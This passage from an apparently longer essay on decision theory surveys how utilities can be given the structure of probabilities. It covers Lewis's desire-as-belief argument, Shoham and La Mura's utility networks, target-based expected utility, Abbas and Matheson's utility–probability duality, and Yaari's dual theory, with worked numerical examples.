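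Bradley and Stefánsson also give a counterexample that involves no learning. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are both likely to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. By the thesis, the probability that saving both is good would have to be nearly 2. To keep it below 1, you would have to put the probability that saving Ann is good below about 1/2. With six friends in the water, that probability could be no higher than about 1/6.

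The problem is that the probability that something is good measures confidence, while utility measures how good it is. Lewis allowed for degrees of goodness in 1988 and extended his proof to rule out the claim that the utility of A equals the goodness the agent expects A to have. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives a version of this claim that is consistent with decision theory and argues that both sides should accept it. It is consistent because it averages goodness over complete outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given A.

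Suppose the bypass has a 0.6 chance of bringing quiet streets (goodness 0.9) and a 0.4 chance of causing floods (goodness 0.2). Its expected goodness is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, which is the woman's utility for it. If the town without a bypass would have a goodness of only 0.1, both outcomes are improvements, so her probability that the bypass is good can be 1. Broome's version still ties desire to belief, but it measures a desire by the expected goodness of the thing desired rather than by the probability that the thing is good.

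The standard gamble's 0.7 for a late parcel and Nesov's rescaled Q both have the form of probabilities, but neither is a belief about what is good. Lewis's proof rules out pairing each event A with its own fixed event whose unconditional probability always equals the utility of A. The conditional probability P(G | A) can still equal that utility however much the agent learns, provided every full state in G is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0.

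## Shoham and La Mura: giving utilities the structure of probabilities

Lewis attacked the idea that a desire is a belief about what is good. In the 1990s, computer scientists pursued a more modest analogy, in which utilities stay distinct from probabilities but have the same mathematical structure. They had learned to store and calculate with very large probability distributions, and hoped the same methods would work for utilities.

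The methods rely on Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows usually run from causes to effects. In a standard example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house alarm, and the alarm may lead either of two neighbours to phone the owner. Each of the five variables is either true or false, so there are 32 states, and a full list of their probabilities requires 31 numbers (the 32nd follows because the probabilities sum to 1). The network requires ten: one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the chance of an alarm given each combination of the two, and two for each neighbour's chance of phoning, with and without an alarm. The probability of any state is the product of five numbers, one for each variable.

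The network needs fewer numbers because it uses independence. Once we know whether the alarm rang, learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability that John will phone, so the network needs no number for that pair. With 30 such variables, a full list would have over a billion entries, while a network in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs at most 120.

Utility functions have the same problem. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (first published in 1995), point out that a probability distribution over N states requires N − 1 probabilities and a utility function requires N − 2 utilities, because two of the utilities only set the zero and the unit. Nobody can answer a billion questions about what they want, so Bacchus and Grove looked for a kind of independence that would reduce the number of utilities needed.

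### Health and wealth

Shoham and La Mura give the example of a person who values health and wealth. Her utility is 5 if she is both healthy and wealthy, 2 if she is only healthy, 1 if she is only wealthy, and 0 if she is neither. She wants to be healthy whether or not she is wealthy, and wealthy whether or not she is healthy. Decision theorists call this utility independence, meaning that her preferences between gambles on one attribute don't depend on the value of the other.

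The two utilities still don't add up, as a pair of lotteries shows.

| | Both | Health only | Wealth only | Neither | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Lottery 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Lottery 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Each lottery gives her a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth. She prefers the second because having both is worth 5 to her, more than the 2 + 1 they are worth separately, so she wants them to be correlated. If having both were worth 3, each lottery would have an expected utility of 1.5. Health and wealth would then be additively independent, meaning that her preferences between lotteries would depend only on the probability of health and the probability of wealth.

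Additive independence is convenient but rare, so Bacchus and Grove used a weaker version that holds once the other attributes are fixed. If X and Y are independent in this sense given Z, the utility function splits into two smaller ones:

U(x, y, z) = f(x, z) + g(y, z)

They drew a graph with a line between any two attributes whose correlation matters to the agent, and proved that one graph can show all such independences exactly. Ten yes-or-no attributes joined in a chain have 1,024 states, but their utilities can all be found by adding entries from nine tables of four numbers. Writing utility as a sum also makes expected utility faster to calculate, because a computer can average each table separately, using only the probabilities of the attributes in that table. If those attributes are already grouped together in the probability network, this adds almost no work.

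But the graph doesn't help with some simple utility functions. If U(x, y, z) is a sum of three terms, one for each pair of attributes, the graph connects all three attributes and doesn't show that the function can be split this way. Bacchus and Grove described a more general kind of independence that covers such cases, but thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to discover it directly. They also acknowledged that graphs of utilities might have limited use.

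### Shoham's utility distributions

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought a leading textbook was misleading when it compared the role of utility independence in decision theory to that of independence in probability theory. In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013; first published in 1997), he imagines a program that plans meals for a man called John. The program might need to know how much John would like beef as a main course given that the starter is salmon mousse, or given that he is a vegetarian. The first condition is about the meal, and the second is about John's tastes. Decision theorists usually use "conditional utility" for the first kind, but Shoham argued that only the second kind works like conditional probability.

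To make this exact he used the utility distribution, which Shoham (1997), in *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities*, had introduced. In the additive version of the health-and-wealth example, health contributes 2 and wealth contributes 1. Dividing by the total gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Shoham calls such ingredients of a person's satisfaction factors. A utility distribution gives each factor *i* a weight kᵢ between 0 and 1, with all the weights summing to 1, and the utility of a state is the total weight of the factors present in it:

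U(s) = Σ kᵢxᵢ(s)

where xᵢ(s) is 1 if factor *i* is present in *s* and 0 if it is absent. The utility of a set of factors is the sum of their weights, just as the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

Shoham then copies the definition of conditional probability:

u(x | y) = u(x and y) / u(y)

Here *x* and *y* are sets of factors, and "x and y" contains the factors that belong to both. Suppose a man values only owning any of three cars: a Rolls-Royce with a weight of 0.1, a Maserati with 0.2 and a Ford with 0.7. We then learn that he gets no pleasure from British cars. All his utility must now come from the other two, so we divide their weights by their total, 0.9. The Ford's weight becomes about 0.78 (the paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 7.77), and the Maserati's becomes about 0.22. The Ford still counts for 3.5 times as much as the Maserati,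 just as ruling out one suspect leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

Independence also applies to utilities. One set of factors is independent of another if its share of the utility stays the same when we learn that all the utility comes from the other set. Shoham adds a Toyota to the example. If the Rolls-Royce and the Ford have weights of 1/3 each and the Maserati and the Toyota 1/6 each, cars from English-speaking countries account for 2/3 of the man's utility. If we learn that he cares only about European cars, the Rolls-Royce accounts for (1/3) / (1/2), which is again 2/3. His taste for cars from English-speaking countries is therefore independent of his taste for European ones.

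An observer can also use ordinary probabilities to handle news about someone's tastes, by treating the person's utilities as unknown quantities. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables* (first published in 2000), shows how to learn a probability distribution over people's utilities from a database of partly completed interviews, assuming that the population divides into groups with similar tastes. News that John is a vegetarian would then make some utility functions more probable. This approach doesn't restrict the form of each person's utilities, whereas Shoham's requires them to be sums of factors.

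### Why states and factors are different sets

Shoham proved that the restriction excludes no utility function over a finite set of states in principle, because some set of factors reproduces each one. The original health-and-wealth utilities need a third factor, "healthy and wealthy together", which adds the missing 2. Dividing each factor's value by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.4 for health, 0.2 for wealth and 0.4 for the combination.

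The method gives a compact representation only when a person's tastes are already simple, because the size of the representation depends on the number of factors. In the best case, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For example, the three cars give eight states but need only three factors. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of states, as it would if every state needed its own factor. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, the number of factors could therefore be anything from about 30 to about a billion.

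Shoham combined the two kinds of distribution in a structure called a bi-distribution. One side has states with probabilities, the other has factors with weights, and a line joins each state to the factors present in it. The expected utility is the weight of each factor times the probability that it is present, added up over all the factors. For the first lottery in the table this is

0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4

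and for the second it is 0.5. Multiplying by 5 returns the original 2 and 2.5. The calculation also shows where the difference comes from, since only the third factor has a different probability in the two lotteries.

States and factors play matching roles in this sum. If we drew a state at random using the probabilities and independently drew a factor using the weights, the expected utility would be the chance that a line joined them.

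But states and factors are different, and Shoham stresses that one set of elements can't in general be additive in both probability and utility. The probabilities of states add because states exclude each other, while their utilities average. Factors can occur together, which is why their contributions to utility add but their probabilities don't. For example, health and wealth each have a probability of 1/2 in both lotteries, but the chance of having at least one is 3/4 in the first lottery and 1/2 in the second.

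Pairing every state with every factor gets around this. Probability and utility are both additive over these pairs, but Shoham concedes that the pairs don't usually correspond to anything intuitive. The probability-weighted utility in Jeffrey's theory is additive over ordinary events, but it can't measure utility alone because it is a product of probability and utility.

### Networks of purposes

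A utility distribution obeys the laws of probability, so the mathematics of Bayesian networks applies to it unchanged. Shoham called the result a utility network. Drawing one was the harder problem, because people can sketch a Bayesian network from knowing roughly what causes what, but utilities have no obvious equivalent of causality.

Shoham proposed that the arrows represent purposes instead of causes. In his example, a person loves art and a particular model of BMW motorcycle. The love of art gives value to visiting the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and to owning a painting by Willem de Kooning. The love of motorcycles gives value to owning the BMW and to reading *Dirt Bike* magazine. Owning the BMW and owning the painting both give value to money. The arrows run from ends to means, and they imply independences. For example, once we know that the person wants to buy the BMW, the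 value they place on money doesn't depend on how much they love motorcycles. The arrows don't predict what the person will do, since someone can long to visit the museum and never go.

Shoham admitted that he didn't know whether people would find factors intuitive in practice. He hoped they could work with familiar sets of factors, such as "having money", as users of Bayesian networks work with events like "it rained" rather than complete states. Another difficulty is that the arrows in a network of ends and means depend on beliefs as well as tastes, although Shoham intended the network for reasoning purely about utilities. The motorcycle lover values money only because they believe it will buy the motorcycle, much as the penicillin in the earlier example was worth giving only because it was likely to work.

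### Expected utility networks

An agent choosing between plans needs expected utilities, which may not break up into manageable parts even when the probabilities and the utilities each do. La Mura and Shoham (2013, first published in 1999) suspected in *Expected Utility Networks* that earlier proposals had struggled because they added utilities, whereas the probabilities of independent events multiply. They therefore defined a kind of utility independence under which utilities multiply too.

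Shoham and La Mura require all utilities to be positive, choose one state as a reference, and divide the utility of every other state by the utility of that one. Two attributes are independent if the ratio for each doesn't depend on the value of the other. Their example uses two new sets of numbers for the health-and-wealth case.

| | Neither | Wealth only | Health only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
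| Scenario A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Scenario B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In scenario A, wealth doubles the person's utility whether she is sick (from 1 to 2) or healthy (from 3 to 6), so health and wealth are independent in the new sense. They aren't additively independent, because wealth adds 1 when she is sick and 3 when she is healthy. In scenario B, wealth adds 1 in both cases, so the attributes are additively independent. They aren't independent in the new sense, because wealth doubles her utility when she is sick but raises it by only a third when she is healthy.

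The numbers in scenario A are Bacchus and Grove's original utilities with 1 added to each, so they represent exactly the same preferences. Adding 2 instead would give 2, 3, 4 and 7, and wealth would then multiply her utility by 1.5 in sickness and by 1.75 in health. Unlike additive independence, multiplicative independence therefore depends on where we put the zero, which expected utility theory leaves open. La Mura and Shoham thought that people would find it natural to compare utilities by order of magnitude, but we can't say how many times better health is than sickness until we have fixed the zero.

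The new definition also fits only some preferences. Engel and Wellman (2008), in *CUI Networks*, remark that multiplicative independence is not necessarily a weaker requirement than additive independence, and their variation on the example shows why. They suppose that having both health and wealth is worth 4, wealth alone 3, health alone 2 and neither 0, so each partly substitutes for the other. These utilities cannot be both positive and multiplicative, wherever zero is placed. If health and wealth each multiplied a positive utility by more than 1, the gain from having both would exceed the sum of the separate gains, but here it is 4 and the sum is 5.

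With these restrictions, utilities take a form very close to that of probabilities. La Mura and Shoham set the utility of the certain event at 1. The utility of any event is then one probability divided by another, as in Nesov's rescaling of the swimmer's utilities. If the four states in scenario A are equally likely, their utilities become 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 2. An event is good news if its utility is above 1 and bad news if it is below 1.

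The conditional utility of F given E is U(E and F) / U(E). Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, has a counterpart for this quantity:

U(F | E) = U(E | F)U(F) / [U(E | F)U(F)P(F | E) + U(E | not F)U(not F)P(not F | E)]

The ordinary rule is the same with P in place of U, but without the last probability in each term of the denominator. The utility rule includes those probabilities because its denominator must equal the utility of E, which is an average over the ways E could be true. Calculating a conditional utility therefore requires probabilities as well as utilities.

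If the four states in Scenario A are equally likely, news that the person is healthy raises her expected utility by a factor of 1.5, whether or not she already knows that she is wealthy. Now suppose that health and wealth tend to go together, with a probability of 0.4 for both, 0.4 for neither and 0.1 for each alone. On the scale in the table, her expected utility is 3.3, and news of health raises it to 5.4, a factor of about 1.64. If she already knows that she is wealthy, her expected utility is 5.2 and news of health raises it to 6, a factor of only 1.15. Her tastes are the same as before, but she could already infer from her wealth that she was probably healthy.

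La Mura and Shoham proved that the expected utilities of two groups of variables multiply if the groups are independent in both probability and utility, given a third group. An expected utility network shows when this happens. It has a node for each variable, solid lines for dependence in probability, and dashed lines for dependence in utility. If every path of solid lines and every path of dashed lines between the two groups passes through the third, then two simple agents can make the decisions for the two groups separately and do as well as one agent that considers everything. Each agent needs to know only about the variables in its own group and the third group.

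Their worked example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values the item at *v*, winning it at a price of *m* multiplies her utility by (1 + v) / (1 + m), and losing leaves her utility unchanged. Her best bid is *v*, because she then wins whenever winning would multiply her utility by more than 1. Economists already knew this answer, and La Mura and Shoham reached it by simplifying the formula directly rather than using their theorem. The example shows that the notation works, but not that the network saves effort. They left computational efficiency for later research.

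### Later designs

Other researchers kept the goal of a network for utilities but gave up the multiplication. Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, use conditional utilities that obey additive versions of the rules of probability. With Bacchus and Grove's original numbers and "neither" as the reference point, health is worth 2 and wealth 1. Wealth given health is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and health given wealth is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Here the utility of having both is the utility of one plus the utility of the other given the first: 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Bayes' rule becomes

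u(health | wealth) = u(wealth | health) + u(health) − u(wealth)

or 4 = 3 + 2 − 1. The sums have the same form as the ordinary rules written with the logarithms of probabilities, since taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

All these quantities are differences between utilities, so adding a constant to every utility leaves them unchanged. This removes the main weakness of the multiplicative version. Brafman and Engel proved that independence defined this way has the same formal properties as independence in probability. They also showed that belief propagation, a standard algorithm for Bayesian networks, can work on utilities with the same guarantees. These utilities resemble probabilities in the rules they follow, but not in what they mean. The probability of health is a sum over all the states in which the person is healthy, while the utility of health here is its value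 with everything else held at the reference point. That value doesn't depend on beliefs, so it isn't the expected utility of being healthy.

Engel and Wellman instead kept the traditional kind of utility independence, which allows attributes to enhance or replace each other. They add a third attribute, living in the city or the country, to health and wealth. For someone in top physical condition, the utilities of being rich, middling and poor are 12, 6 and 3 in the city and 10, 6 and 4 in the country. Multiplying the city numbers by 2/3 and adding 2 gives the country numbers, so this person ranks gambles on wealth the same way in both places. The same is true at the other levels of health, with different multipliers. But wealth affects where someone in top condition prefers to live. The rich prefer the city (12 against 10) and the poor prefer the country (4 against 3).

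Given health, wealth is therefore independent of location, but location isn't independent of wealth. This can't happen with probabilities, where independence is always symmetric. Additive and multiplicative independence are also symmetric, and neither holds anywhere in this example. Engel and Wellman's network can still use the one-way independence to shorten the utility function, though the computer then has to work with a more complicated formula. Their design is more general because it departs from the analogy with probability and allows independence to be one-way.

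Leonelli and Smith (2017), in *Directed Expected Utility Networks*, returned to the idea of representing probabilities and utilities in one diagram. They knew of only one earlier attempt, La Mura and Shoham's, and objected that it relied on a nonstandard notion of conditional utility and that nobody had developed fast ways to compute with it. They measured each conditional utility on a scale from 0 at a poor reference value to 1 at a good one, as in the standard gamble, so that changing the utility function's zero point or unit makes no difference.

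Leonelli and Smith (2016) were building a system to help local authorities in Britain judge policies on food poverty. An initial study had added up the utilities of the different outcomes, but discussions with the people involved showed that this was far from ideal. The version in *Directed expected utility networks* has three attributes: health, education and social unrest. The value of good test results sometimes seemed to depend on how many children were in hospital with malnutrition, so a dashed arrow for utility runs from health to education. Solid arrows for probability join all three, because a sick child may fail tests, and sickness and failure may both lead to unrest.

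Leonelli and Smith give two algorithms that find the expected utility by averaging out the variables step by step, starting from the end of the network. The faster one follows almost the same steps as existing methods for influence diagrams (Bayesian networks with extra nodes for decisions and their value), so programmers could adapt code they already have. Both algorithms work only if the utility arrows form no loops. Even then, the full formula for the utility function generally has 2ⁿ terms for *n* attributes, though the faster algorithm avoids handling many of them at once.

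### What people use now

Engel and Wellman noted in 2008 that networks for utilities had never been as successful as networks for probabilities, and the gap is still visible. *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) compares a wide range of programs for Bayesian networks alone. Most analysts use simpler tools for utilities. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes adding up a separate value for each criterion as the standard way to represent preferences over options with several criteria. Researchers are also still improving influence diagrams, and *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) offers a new method of finding the best decision in them.

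Some organizations treat value as a variable to predict in an ordinary Bayesian network, so it needs no separate calculus. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) studies a software developer that uses such networks to estimate the value of the options in two kinds of recurring decision. The probabilities come from the judgements of professionals who take part in the decisions.

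*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes an idea similar to Shoham's network that runs from ends to means. It starts with a causal diagram of a patient's treatment, in which an antibiotic affects symptoms and adverse reactions, these affect the length of the hospital stay, and all of them except the antibiotic directly affect the patient's welfare. The analyst asks about welfare first, then about length of stay given welfare, then about symptoms and adverse reactions given welfare and length of stay, and finally about the antibiotic given its direct effects. The last answer is zero if the antibiotic has no value apart from what it does for the patient. The utility function is the sum of the answers. A Bayesian network records the probability of each variable given its direct causes, whereas this procedure records the utility of each variable given its direct effects.

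## Utility as the probability of reaching a target

The delivery robot's utilities are 0 for "lost", 0.7 for "late" and 1 for "on time". The increases between them, 0.7 from "lost" to "late" and 0.3 from "late" to "on time", form a probability distribution, although the utilities themselves do not. The increases sum to 1 because the scale runs from 0 to 1, and each utility is the total of the increases up to that state.

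The cumulative distribution function of an uncertain sum of money gives the probability that the sum is at or below each amount. Its value at $50, for example, is the probability that the sum is $50 or less. The function never falls as the amount grows, and it ends at 1. A utility function for money behaves the same way if more is better and we give the worst possible sum a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Apart from a technical condition on jumps, any such utility function is also the cumulative distribution function of some uncertain quantity.

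### Expected utility as the chance of meeting a target

*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) interprets this quantity as a target that the agent hopes to match or beat. Suppose the robot's customer hasn't said how urgent the parcel is. With probability 0.7 the customer only needs it to arrive, and with probability 0.3 the customer needs it on time. A late parcel is then good enough with probability 0.7, which is the utility of "late". The fast route satisfies the customer whenever the parcel arrives, so its chance of success is 0.8. The slow route's chance is 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.695. These chances of success are the expected utilities of the two routes.

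In general, let T be the target and let U(s) be P(T ≤ s), the probability that state *s* is at least as good as the target. If the target is independent of what the act brings about, then

P(the result meets T) = Σ P(s | a) × P(T ≤ s) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s) = EU(a)

The first step requires independence, meaning that the chance that a late parcel would be good enough is the same whether or not the parcel turns out to be late.

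The formula also gives a meaning to differences in utility. The difference U(*y*) − U(*x*) is the probability that the target lies above *x* but no higher than *y*, so that *y* meets it and *x* doesn't. Checking whether a result meets a target only requires ranking the two, so the sizes of the differences come from the target's probabilities.

Attitudes to risk then depend on where the target is likely to be. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the utility function rises fastest at the bottom, so low targets are the most likely. A modest sum will then probably be enough, and there is little reason to gamble for more. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a target pessimistic and compare it to a belief in Murphy's Law. That description fits if the target represents what the agent would get otherwise, but if it represents what the agent needs, expecting a low target is optimistic.

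Many people are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses. This pattern follows if the most likely target is what they already have, because utility then rises fastest around their current wealth. Losses also tend to affect people more than gains of the same size. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest, without offering data, that this may partly reflect the use of students in experiments, since people with little money can't expect to lose much more than they own.

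They give three accounts of what the target might be. It might be what the agent would get by avoiding the choice, such as what a gambler would get by leaving the casino and playing the stock market. It might be the wealth needed to escape ruin, which the agent doesn't know exactly. Or it might be the prize that someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admit they don't find any of these completely convincing.

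### Decisions based on targets

In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extended the result to Savage's theory, in which the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities. They proved that nobody can tell whether an agent who obeys Savage's axioms is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. They recommend targets mainly because people find them easier to discuss. A manager could sketch a curve showing which targets are more or less likely, instead of answering a series of standard gambles, and an analyst could add up the area under the curve to get the utilities.

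Maximizing the probability of reaching a target resembles ordinary preferences only if the target is uncertain. Someone with a fixed target of $100 gets no utility from $99 and no more from $1,000 than from $100. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) finds that an investor who maximizes the chance of beating a fixed target follows an essentially all-or-nothing strategy. When the target could be any of many values, a payoff that reaches only some of them still has some utility.

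Bordley and LiCalzi also apply targets to group decisions. In one of their examples, three executives place the lowest acceptable profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%. If they share one target, their utility functions are different estimates of it, and they can compare evidence and perhaps average their probabilities. If each has a personal target, they need a rule for combining the targets. Suppose a plan meets one of two partners' targets with probability 0.8 and the other's with probability 0.5, independently. It satisfies both with probability 0.4 and at least one with probability 0.9, and the partners still have to decide which probability to maximize. The distinction between shared and personal targets is useful, and it can't be inferred from the utility functions alone. But describing a conflict of values in terms of targets makes it a question of fact only if the group shares a target.

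### Abbas and Matheson's duality

Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, use the same likeness without supposing that there is a target. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of a lottery over money and f its density, the rate at which F rises. They define the utility density u as the rate at which U rises, which economists call marginal utility. It is never negative, and the total area under it is 1. Integrating by parts gives

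∫ U(x)f(x) dx = 1 − ∫ F(x)u(x) dx

The integral on the left is the expected utility. Abbas and Matheson call the one on the right the expected disutility, and it has the same form with utility and probability exchanged.

The exchange produces a new quantity. Decision analysts already use the certain equivalent, x̃, which is the sure sum that the agent likes exactly as much as the lottery, so that U(x̃) is the expected utility. It replaces the lottery with a single amount and keeps the utility function. The aspiration equivalent, x̂, keeps the lottery and replaces the utility function with a single fixed target that gives the same expected utility. It satisfies F(x̂) = expected disutility, and therefore

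U(x̃) + F(x̂) = 1

The chance that the lottery pays more than x̂ is 1 − F(x̂), which equals the expected utility.

In their worked example, a lottery pays between $0 and $200. Its density is a symmetric triangle with its peak at $100, and the agent's utility function is

U(x) = (1 − e^(−0.03x)) / (1 − e^(−6))

The coefficient 0.03 measures risk aversion. The lottery has the same distribution as the sum of two independent amounts, each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, so the average of e^(−0.03x) is ((1 − e^(−3)) / 3)², or about 0.1003. The expected utility is then 0.8997 / 0.9975, or about 0.902. Abbas and Matheson print 0.899, apparently because they left out the denominator.

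Setting U(x̃) to 0.902 gives a certain equivalent of about $77, the sure amount the agent would accept in exchange for the lottery. Below $100 the lottery's cumulative distribution is F(x) = x² / 20,000. Setting F(x) to 0.098 gives an aspiration equivalent of about $44, which the lottery has a 90% chance of exceeding.

Abbas and Matheson propose the aspiration equivalent as a target for managers. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching a target may choose a project that is worse for the company. Suppose a company with the utility function above can choose between the triangular lottery and a second project that is equally likely to earn any amount from $60 to $100.

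| | Triangular, $0–200 | Even, $60–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| Certain equivalent | $76.6 | $78.0 |
| Chance of beating the certain equivalent | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Aspiration equivalent | $44.3 | $63.8 |
| Chance of beating the aspiration equivalent | 0.902 | 0.906 |

The company slightly prefers the second project. A manager with a fixed target of $100 would choose the first, since the second can't earn more than that. A manager who had to beat the chosen project's certain equivalent would also choose the first. A manager whose target was the chosen project's aspiration equivalent would choose the second, as the company would want.

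This works by construction. Whoever sets the targets must first calculate each project's expected utility, and so already knows which project is better. The method gives the manager a reason to choose that project, but doesn't help anyone find it. Abbas and Matheson also assume that the company trusts the manager's forecasts, so a manager who understated a project's prospects would get an easier target.

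Exchanging the two functions turns the problem of one agent choosing among lotteries into that of a firm with one lottery choosing among agents. Abbas and Matheson imagine a brokerage that wants to advertise a high target for a fund and has three possible managers, who differ only in their aversion to risk. The least risk-averse manager has an aspiration equivalent of about $2 million, which the fund has slightly less than an even chance of reaching. The most risk-averse has an aspiration equivalent of about $1.1 million, which the fund has a nearly three in four chance of reaching. The firm picks the least risk-averse manager, who has the lowest expected utility of the three. The mathematics is as sound as in the original problem, but it is harder to think of a firm that would want to choose a manager this way.

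### Maximum-entropy utility

If utilities have the form of probabilities, methods for assigning probabilities with little evidence should also work for utilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every outcome the same probability when he had no reason to favour any of them. In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas proposes a matching "principle of insufficient preference". If we know only how someone ranks a set of states, we should space the utilities evenly. Five ranked states then get utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

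For sums of money Abbas uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

h = −∫ u(x) ln u(x) dx

If we know only that more money is better and that the amount lies between *a* and *b*, the utility density with the most entropy is the flat one, 1 / (b − a). Integrating it gives a linear utility function, so the agent ranks lotteries by their average payout. A fixed target puts the whole density at one point, where its entropy is lowest.

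More information changes the result. If we know the utilities of a few sums, the method joins them with straight lines. If we know only the mean of the utility density over all positive sums, it gives an exponential utility function like the one in the lottery example.

The problem is that the answer depends on how we describe the options. With the robot's three states, the method gives "late" a utility of 0.5. If the designers also distinguish four kinds of damage, all worse than lateness but better than loss, there are seven states and the utility of "late" rises to 5/6. The slow route's expected utility is then 0.1 + 0.85 × 5/6 = 0.808, so the robot takes it rather than the fast route, even though neither route ever damages a parcel.

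The scale matters in the same way. For sums between $1 and $10,000, a flat density over dollars gives a utility of one half to about $5,000, while a flat density over the logarithm of dollars gives it to $100. Abbas presents the logarithm as an uninformative utility function too, because a standard rule for assigning probabilities without evidence leads to it. An agent with the first utility function is neutral towards risk and an agent with the second is strongly averse to it, so knowing the order of someone's preferences doesn't settle their attitude to risk. A straight-line utility function is a reasonable starting point for an interview about someone's preferences, but it can't reliably replace the interview.

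### Yaari's dual theory and the Chambers, Liu and Wang theorem

The economist Menahem Yaari had already exchanged the roles of money and probability in choice theory. Expected utility theory weights outcomes by their probabilities and lets the value of an extra dollar vary. In Yaari (1987), *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, the agent values every dollar equally but reweights the probabilities. A lottery X is worth ∫ f(P(X > t)) dt, where *f* is the weighting function. If f(½) is 0.3, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $30, so the agent is cautious even though each dollar has the same value. Yaari replaced von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which concerns mixing the probabilities of lotteries, with one about mixing their payments. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* notes that the theory explains some behaviour that conflicts with expected utility, but creates the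 reverse anomalies.

*A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (Chambers, Liu and Wang, 2025) proves that each of these two operations determines the other. A utility transform changes the amounts in a lottery but not their probabilities. With a square-root utility, an even chance of $0 or $100 becomes an even chance of 0 or 10. A probability distortion keeps the amounts and changes the cumulative probabilities, for example by raising the chance of the lower amount from 0.5 to 0.7. Applying both, in either order, gives 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3.

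The theorem covers rules that turn one probability distribution over amounts into another. Two such rules commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. When utility functions are continuous and never decreasing, a rule commutes with every utility transform if and only if it is a probability distortion, and with every probability distortion if and only if it is a utility transform. Replacing a lottery with its average, for example, does not commute with taking square roots. If a lottery gives equal chances of $0 and $100, averaging first gives $50, whose square root is about 7.1, while taking square roots first gives an average of 5.

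Chambers and colleagues explain the result by noting that an expected-utility maximizer values an outcome in the same way however likely it is, while an agent like Yaari's reweights a probability in the same way whatever the outcome. This symmetry is exact, but the distortion describes how the agent treats known chances, not how likely the agent believes something is. The theorem therefore pairs utility with another attitude to risk rather than with probability itself. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the economic applications are not yet fully clear.

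### States with several attributes

The target reading requires the states to be ordered, but they don't have to be amounts of money. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that the agent's own ranking is enough if it is complete, as it is for the robot's three states. Difficulties arise when a state has several attributes and the target sets a separate standard for each.

Shoham and La Mura's example gave utilities of 5 for health and wealth together, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. These fit a target that requires health alone with probability 0.4, wealth alone with probability 0.2 and both with probability 0.4, which are also the weights of Shoham's factors. But Engel and Wellman's variation, with utilities of 4 for both, 3 for wealth, 2 for health and 0 for neither, would need a target that requires both with probability −0.25. Castagnoli and Li Calzi attribute the problem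 to the shape of distribution functions with several variables. If the agent must meet every standard, these functions can't represent attributes that partly replace each other.

Bordley and LiCalzi respond by allowing "or" in the target. A house might be worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good. In Engel and Wellman's case, suppose that either health or wealth is enough with probability 0.25, only wealth is enough with probability 0.5, and only health is enough with probability 0.25. This target reproduces the utilities, but so does one for which either is enough with probability 0.5, only wealth is enough with probability 0.25, and both are necessary with probability 0.25. Allowing "or" therefore lets targets fit more preferences, but we can no longer infer which target the agent has from its preferences.

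### Targets that depend on the lottery

Independence can fail even when the states have a clear order. A 6% return on savings may beat the saver's target when prices are steady and miss it when inflation is high. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each level of inflation, or restating the returns and the target in real terms. Separate targets amount to a state-dependent utility, which raises the same difficulty as Mr. Smith's bets. An observer can't separate the probability of high inflation from the chance of meeting the target when inflation is high without a further assumption, for example that the best return always meets the target and the worst never does.

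Dependence between a prospect and the target can also make a better prospect less likely to succeed. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example with five independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. The target is the smaller of the first two. One prospect pays the larger of those two, so it always meets the target. Another pays the largest of the remaining three and has a better chance of exceeding any given amount. However, it falls short of the target when the first two numbers are the two largest of the five, which happens with probability 1/10.

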